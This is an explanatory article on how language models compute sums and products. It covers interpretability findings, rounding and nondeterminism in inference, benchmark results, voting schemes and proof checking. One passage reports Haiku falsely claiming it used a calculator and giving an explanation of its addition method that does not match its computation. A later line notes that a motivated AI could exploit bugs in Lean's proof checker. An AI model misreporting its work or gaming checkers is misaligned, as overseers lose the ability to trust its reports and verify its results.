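The estimate of the sum can be off by up to 4 and the answer will still be exact, because the last digit is known. Knowing only the last digit and the tens digits of the two numbers isn't enough. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. If the estimate of each number is off by at most 2, the answer is still exact, but errors of 3 in the same direction can change it by 10.

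Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether missed carries caused the low answers, but such answers were no more common when the units digits added up to more than ten. They suspect the errors come from the step that turns the helix into logits, which also favours small numbers.

Haiku needs something like the pair feature for the same reason that a single affine map can't compute exclusive-or. A single unit that reads the two numbers directly and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect exactly the sums that equal 5.

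Interventions mostly agreed with the traced paths. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, which is about the right size and ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92 because 6 + 6 ends in 2.

Haiku also uses the pair feature outside sums. The feature became active in a citation where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal that first appeared in 1960. The correct year is 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a similar reuse in Llama, which applies base-10 addition to concepts that repeat in a cycle, such as months.

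### Why waves suit limited precision

If a hundred numbers are equally spaced on a line from −1 to 1, consecutive numbers are 0.02 apart. On a circle of radius 1 that repeats every 10 numbers, they are 0.62 apart, about thirty times as far. A model can misread the angle on this circle by almost 18° and still get the last digit right. On a circle with period 5, it can be off by almost 36° and still get the remainder after division by 5, and with period 2 it can be off by almost 90° and still tell odd from even. The remainder and the parity together determine the last digit. For example, only numbers ending in 5 are both odd and divisible by 5.

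The 8-bit format E5M2 can't store 9 and rounds it to 8. But if we place the ten digits on a circle and round both coordinates to E5M2, all ten points stay different.

Storing a number's approximate size and its last digit separately also extends the range of whole numbers that can be identified exactly. E4M3 holds only multiples of 8 between 64 and 128, so it stores 95 as 96, but the last digit 5 still identifies the number as 95. Bfloat16 holds every whole number only up to 256. With the last digit stored separately, it can identify every whole number up to 2,048, because rounding changes the size by at most 4.

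Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a similar idea on GPT-J. They fitted a straight line to the model's number vectors and added numbers by adding their positions on the line. The line fit almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but this method gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got over 80% right. They conjecture that the circles protect against errors. The errors in this test come from imprecise learned vectors, not from floating-point rounding.

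### Where the accounts disagree

Kantamneni and Tegmark found an algorithm for addition in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, while Nikankin and colleagues found none in the same two models. Much of this conflict comes from describing the models at different levels. A neuron that is active for every sum ending in 5 is one of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe, and also one position on the clock that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, they recovered about 75% of the performance with the real inputs.

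Other findings fit the clock less well. Waves don't describe Haiku's features for sums that begin with certain digits. The helix of the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms.

The accounts also differ on which parts of the model do the arithmetic. In Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, attention is important for getting the remainders right. In GPT-J, attention mostly moves numbers to the last position, and the feed-forward layers do the calculation. The models and their training differ, so both findings can be correct.

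### Longer sums and newer models

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the sum one digit at a time from the left, and its internal vectors vary smoothly with the same total that the hand-built powers-of-ten networks use to find a carry. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add to 14 and the ones digits to 11, so this total is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

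Errors were frequent when the total was close to a whole number and rare in between. Random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 fits this pattern. Noise of that size would make the model get the carry wrong about 27% of the time at a total of 0.97, and practically never at 1.51. Rounding a number just above 1 to bfloat16 changes it by at most 0.004, so a single rounding can't explain the noise.

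The model usually had the column's own sum right. Wen and colleagues used probes to read that sum and the carry from the model's vectors, then used those two values to correct its digits. This made 86.7% of the digits right, compared with 96.0% when they used the true carry instead of the probe's.

The waves may matter less in newer models. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma4-12B on sums and differences between 0 and 99, with its thinking mode off. They found that 22 of 3,840 directions control the answer. Swapping the activations along these directions between two prompts changed the answer to the other prompt's in 69% to 86% of cases. The 11 most wave-like directions recovered only 23% of this effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

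Gemma writes each digit as a separate token, but it has the whole answer before it writes the first one. Nine of the 22 directions control the current digit, while the other 13 encode the number without affecting that digit. When Juan and colleagues changed the number encoded in those 13 from 52 to 57, the model still wrote 5, and in 77.6% of cases its next digit was 7. Ministral-3-14B behaved the same way.

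*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found readable waves of period 10 in every model it tested, including two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Qwen3.6-35B. On a counting task, rotating the wave should have increased the answer by 1 to 9. The answer changed in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to the predicted value, so the models don't seem to use the wave for this task.

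### Multiplication

Nikankin and colleagues also found rule-like neurons for multiplication. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation are specific to that operation. The helix explains multiplication less well than addition. For a × 1.5 in GPT-J, the helix raised the right answer's logit by 5.16, while the nine directions of greatest variation raised it by 6.65.

The small network that Bai and colleagues trained to multiply four-digit numbers also represents digits with waves of periods 10, 5 and 2. The evidence is weaker than for addition, because there are only ten digits, and ten such waves can fit any pattern over them.

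*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that small transformers that learned multiplication with remainders do it by adding exponents. For example, when divided by 7, the first six powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 6 by 5, which come from the third and fifth powers, we add 3 and 5 to get 8. The remainders repeat every six powers, like hours on a clock, so the eighth power leaves the same remainder as the second, which is 2. Dividing 30 by 7 does leave 2. Earlier analyses arranged the numbers in their usual order instead of by exponent, which made this simple calculation look like a confusing mixture of all frequencies.

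Juan and colleagues report that large models form representations during multiplication that change from layer to layer. *Close enough?* (2026) investigates whether noisy carries, which can explain errors in addition, also explain errors in multiplication.

### What the accounts leave out

Most of these experiments use models with 4 to 14 billion weights and numbers below 1,000, which many models read as single tokens. They study answers the model gives directly. A reasoning model that writes out a long multiplication combines many such small steps, and these experiments can't detect mistakes it may make in copying or ordering them.

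The explanations also cover only part of each model. Anthropic's largest substitute for Haiku, which has 30 million features, had a reconstruction error of about 22%. The researchers had to group and name the features by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) had a language model do this for about 200 sums, and only 12 of the 1,885 groups got a name that described an arithmetic mechanism. The groups still scored well on the usual measures of interpretability, so a good score doesn't mean the labels explain the calculation. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calls a unified account of arithmetic in language models an open problem.

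### What models report about their own method

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The traced paths contain no such sequence. Training on many human explanations of addition taught Haiku to explain sums the way people do. It learned to add through separate adjustments to its weights, and nothing forced the resulting method to match the explanation.

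The steps a model writes down sometimes match what it computed. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the tracing showed that it did work out the square root of 64. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the tracing suggests that it guessed.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can report their internal states correctly, but not consistently. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether training can make models' explanations match their calculations. Until training achieves this, a model's description of how it got a sum is weak evidence about its method.

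## Rounding and calculation errors in models in use

Most people use language models that run in data centres, in low-precision formats, on chips that process many requests at once. Both the low precision and the shared processing affect rounding, which can change which token comes next. Models also make calculation errors unrelated to rounding, especially in long calculations.

### Fewer bits per number

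A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes of memory in a 16-bit format, one terabyte in an 8-bit format and half a terabyte in a 4-bit format. Chips also move and multiply shorter numbers faster. For years the usual format for large models was bfloat16, which has 16 bits, but companies have since moved part of the work to fewer bits. DeepSeek used 8-bit floating-point numbers for most of the matrix multiplications when it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights in a 4-bit format.

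Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and stores a scale for each group. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.7 and the scale is 0.1. The 16 codes then represent the multiples of 0.1 from −0.8 to 0.7, and a weight of 0.234 rounds to 0.2. Bfloat16 would store the same weight with an error below 0.0005.

Rounding causes only small losses of accuracy on general tests. In 2024 Eldar Kurtić and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models and found no loss with 8-bit floating-point numbers and a loss of 1% to 3% with 8-bit whole numbers. Models with 4-bit weights and 16-bit intermediate results did about as well as those with 8-bit whole numbers.

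Arithmetic is more sensitive, as the drop of up to nearly 20% in Feng and colleagues' 4-bit model shows. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model, to carry out single steps of written arithmetic, such as adding two digits and a carry. Running an early version of this network in 4 bits lowered some margins from +9.4 to −8.9, which made clearly right answers clearly wrong. At least one logit must move by more than 9 to cause such a change. Running the final network in 16 bits instead of 32 changed the smallest margin for each group of operations by less than 1.

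One reason for the difference is how many tokens have to be right. If low precision makes one token in a hundred wrong, the score drops by about one point out of 100 on a multiple-choice test where each answer is a single letter, and by about 18 points on a test where each answer is 20 digits with one token per digit.

### The same question, different answers

At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The lab sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

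All 1,000 texts agreed on the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct and had nearly equal logits, so rounding determined which one the model chose. The texts diverged further at later near-ties.

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. The lab explains that the operations in a forward pass add numbers in a fixed order for a given input. Many engineers had thought that the chip's parallel units add their parts in whatever order they finish, which would change the rounded total from run to run.

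The lab traced the differences to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size changes the order of additions, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between the requests.

The lab showed the effect with a single matrix product. It multiplied one row by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, starting with that same row, by the same matrix. In exact arithmetic, the first row of the second result would be identical to the first result. In float32, they differed by as much as 1,669. The entries ran from −1,000 to 1,000, so a running total in this product can reach about a billion before most of it cancels, and float32 numbers of that size are 64 apart.

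The fix is to add numbers in the same order for every batch size. This is hardest in attention, because servers keep the results for tokens they have already processed and may handle a text in pieces. Suppose the software adds in blocks of 32, with 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones. Handling the stored and new tokens separately takes three blocks plus two, while handling all 128 together takes four. The lab's version always lays out stored and new tokens together. It also splits long sums into pieces of a fixed size, so a sum of 1,000 terms becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of how many chips are free.

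With these changes, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, and the improved deterministic version took 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the approach, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

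The fix makes answers repeatable but not necessarily correct. If the wrong token has the highest logit, the model now makes the same mistake every time. Repeatability matters more in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on text it has just generated. If the training software rounds differently from the software that generated the text, the model is in effect learning from the output of a slightly different model. In one of the lab's experiments, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. When both programs rounded identically, training ran smoothly without a correction.

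### When the likeliest token disappears

A mismatch between two number formats can cause worse errors than reversing a near-tie. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes such a case on Google's TPU chips, one of three kinds of hardware that run its Claude models.

The models computed next-token probabilities in bfloat16. The TPU's vector unit works in float32, so the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, converted some operations to float32 to speed them up. Operations that should have agreed on the most likely token then ran at different precisions and sometimes disagreed, which dropped that token from consideration.

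As a simplified example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.505. One operation finds the highest probability in float32 and gets 0.505. The next operation keeps only tokens with at least this probability, but it reads the probabilities in bfloat16, which rounds 0.505 to 0.50390625. No token meets the threshold, so the program discards the most likely token.

Anthropic noticed the missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. This exposed a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method's designers accepted mistakes among the unlikely tokens, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought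 it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Anthropic then switched to an exact method and moved more operations to float32, accepting a small loss of speed. The other two faults in the postmortem were unrelated to rounding. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other was a configuration error that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's routine tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

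### How accurately models calculate

Small models that have to answer immediately still get many multiplications of short numbers wrong. *Close enough?* tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems, the largest of them three digits by four digits. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama-3.2-3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average.

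The account of addition errors as noise near a carry fit the errors in these products worse than a constant error rate did. In Qwen3.5-2B, 92.7% of the wrong tens digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the right digit, compared with about 44% for random guesses. This would be expected if the model tracks parity more reliably than the digit itself, as a wave of period 2 would allow. The pattern was weaker in the two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma.

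Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the difficulty of a multiplication by its load, which is the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of nonzero digits. The load of 47 × 36 is 16. Accuracy fell steeply as the load grew and was often close to zero above 100, the load of two five-digit numbers without zeros. Balter and colleagues also presented the problems as images and sound. The models read the numbers correctly in more than 99% of checks, so most errors came from the calculation.

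Written steps have made a large difference, and so has a year of progress. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested models from 2025 on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits, using 100 sums for each length. Most models already made errors at 20 digits. The errors were mainly of two kinds:

- **Misalignment.** The model shifts one number by a place or more. For 555,555 + 123,456, for example, shifting the first number by one place gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011.
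- **Close carries.** The model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

Together these explained 92.4% of errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% by GPT-5. GPT-5 did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three digits. Its software cuts numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so numbers of other lengths end in an incomplete group.

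By mid-2026 the best models could multiply numbers of ordinary length. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) tests dozens of models on seven multiplications, five times each, with numbers of up to nine digits. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right.

In the first round, in May 2025, no model solved the hardest product, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. But the answer key contained a rounding error, so a correct answer would not have matched it. The exact product is 121,932,631,112,635,269, and the test calculated it in JavaScript, whose ordinary numbers are float64 values, spaced 16 apart at that size.

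Mohsenvand ran a harder comparison on 31 October 2026, using 20 problems of each length. The models had no tools and could write up to 32,768 tokens, including their reasoning.

| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 15 digits | Products, 20 digits | All 220 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 216 |
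| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 7 | 168 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 3 | 149 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 121 |

The first three models got all 120 products right and made errors only in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. In the August survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) describes errors in adding large integers as routine across frontier models. The leading models no longer make such errors routinely with numbers of up to 100 digits.

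Many of the other failures, including most errors of the open models in the table, occurred because the model ran out of tokens before finishing. A budget of 32,768 tokens allows about 33 tokens for each column of a 1,000-digit sum. The errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were harder to notice because these models finished well within the budget and presented wrong sums in the same form as correct ones. The wrong sums differed from the correct ones in 1 to 637 digits.

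A model that makes errors can still get a perfect score on a test. If it gets one product in 40 wrong on average, it has about a 5% chance of getting 120 out of 120 right.

### Errors that add up

Suppose a calculation takes 1,000 steps, and each step independently has a 99.9% chance of being right. The probability that all the steps are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is about 0.005%. To finish 1,000 steps without an error 99% of the time, a model must average no more than about one mistake per 100,000 steps.

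Bie and colleagues found that close carries follow this formula fairly well. Each borderline column seems to have the same chance of going wrong, whatever happens in the others. In a random sum, about 19% of the columns add up to 9 or 10, so a sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 19 such columns. If the model has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong, it gets about 68% of these sums right.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the newest models' reliability. GPT-6.1 Sol got three of the 40 longest sums wrong. Those sums have 26,000 columns in total, which suggests about one mistake in 8,700 columns, or 99.99% accuracy per column. With only three mistakes, the true error rate could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

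The formula overstates the chance of error for a model that rereads and corrects its work, and understates it if the error rate rises as the text gets longer.

### A million steps by voting

A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves would make about 1,050 mistakes in the 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, and would have about a 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ chance of making none. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues nevertheless completed the puzzle without an error. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason in writing before it answers.

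A separate call to the model chose each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The text the model had to read therefore stayed short.

For each move the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. Let p be the probability that a single answer is right, and assume that all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. If the system requires a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

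pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If p is 99.9% and k is 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion times. The table shows the resulting chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Lead required | Each answer 99% right | Each answer 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 99.9999% |

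The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, more votes make that answer more likely to win. The answers must also be able to differ, and greedy decoding with fixed rounding would make them identical. The system therefore took the first answer at temperature zero and sampled the others at 0.1.

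Some moves were harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that about 10% of answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. The system discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and requested new ones.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because it splits into small steps and the prompt included the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to measure how reliably models carry out instructions, and left open how a system could find suitable steps when the task doesn't provide them.

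### Testing every possible step

Voting makes errors rare, while Mohsenvand's network avoids them by limiting what each step can depend on. A surrounding program writes the numbers on a sheet of cells and gives the network only three cells at a time, for instance a 5, a 6 and an empty carry cell. In one forward pass, the network returns the result for that column, along with the next operation if the procedure needs one. The program writes down the output and moves on to the next step.

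In column addition the carry cell is empty or holds a 1, and each of the other two cells is empty or holds one of ten digits. That makes 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible views. Multiplication, subtraction, division and the other procedures bring the total to 2,446. The output depends only on the view, so a network that is right on all 2,446 views is right at every step of every problem, however long. (Wei's cellular automaton for multiplication can be checked completely for the same reason.)

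The network passed all 2,446 tests when run in 16-bit precision in a web browser on a laptop. The smallest margin was 3.02, for 5 + 6 without a carry, so changes of less than 1.51 in any logit cannot change the answer. In the batches that Mohsenvand tried, processing several views together changed no logit by more than 1.09. The network also solved all 220 problems in the comparison with the larger models.

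Mohsenvand also proved a converse in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If each step can read the earlier steps, as in a chain of thought, no finite set of tests can guarantee that a model is right on longer inputs. The proof constructs networks that pass every test up to a given length and fail beyond it, because a small wrong contribution from attention grows with the length of the text until it outweighs the right answer. High scores on long sums are therefore evidence that a reasoning model adds correctly, but they can't guarantee that it will do so on longer ones.

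The guarantee covers the network's steps but not the ordinary program that lays out the numbers and moves the view. It holds only for the hardware and software used in the tests, because another chip may round differently.

### Exact tools and the choice of question

A simpler way to get exact answers is to run a program that the model writes, although the result depends on the kind of numbers the program uses. Python's whole numbers can have any length, while JavaScript's ordinary numbers are rounded, as in the faulty answer key. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on long sums when it could run code, and its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the answer.

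For harder problems, the difficulty is deciding what to calculate. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) gave models access to SageMath, a system that can work with exact fractions and formulas. With SageMath, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 73.7% of the problems, up from 66.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 69.9%, up from 66.9%. Both models still failed to solve more than a quarter of the problems, and 22.6% of Opus 4.8's calls to SageMath exceeded the time limit.

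Mohsenvand's network has the same division within a single system. A second version can hold a conversation and call the exact procedures when it needs them. It wrote the correct calculation for 98.3% of expressions in running text, 96.7% of equations and 92.8% of word problems. In about 7% of the word problems, it therefore carried out the wrong calculation exactly. On 1,069 school problems not used in its development, this version scored 49.1%, compared with 54.9% for the original model, because the extra training had weakened its reasoning over several steps.

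Proof checkers apply this kind of checking to arguments. If a model makes an error, the proof checker Lean rejects the proof and the model can try again. Aaronson (2026) reported on 20 November, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the prime numbers are spread very evenly. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. If a line has ten tokens and a model gets one token in 10,000 wrong, a single uncorrected attempt of that length would contain about 17,000 errors. Lean makes it possible to find and replace them.

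The checker has to be correct, and bugs in Lean's core once allowed proofs of 0 = 1. Aaronson wants the remaining weaknesses fixed urgently because a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit them. At the time, several AI results without a Lean proof had needed to be withdrawn, but none with one had.

A proof checker also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Five days later Aaronson mentioned minor discrepancies between some of the AI companies' Lean proofs and the versions written in ordinary mathematical language, and warned against treating them as reasons to doubt the results. In other cases a small difference can change the meaning. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 is 0 when both are natural numbers. If someone tries to state that a is never less than b by writing a − b ≥ 0, the statement is true for any two natural numbers, and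 Lean will accept a proof of it even if a is always less than b.
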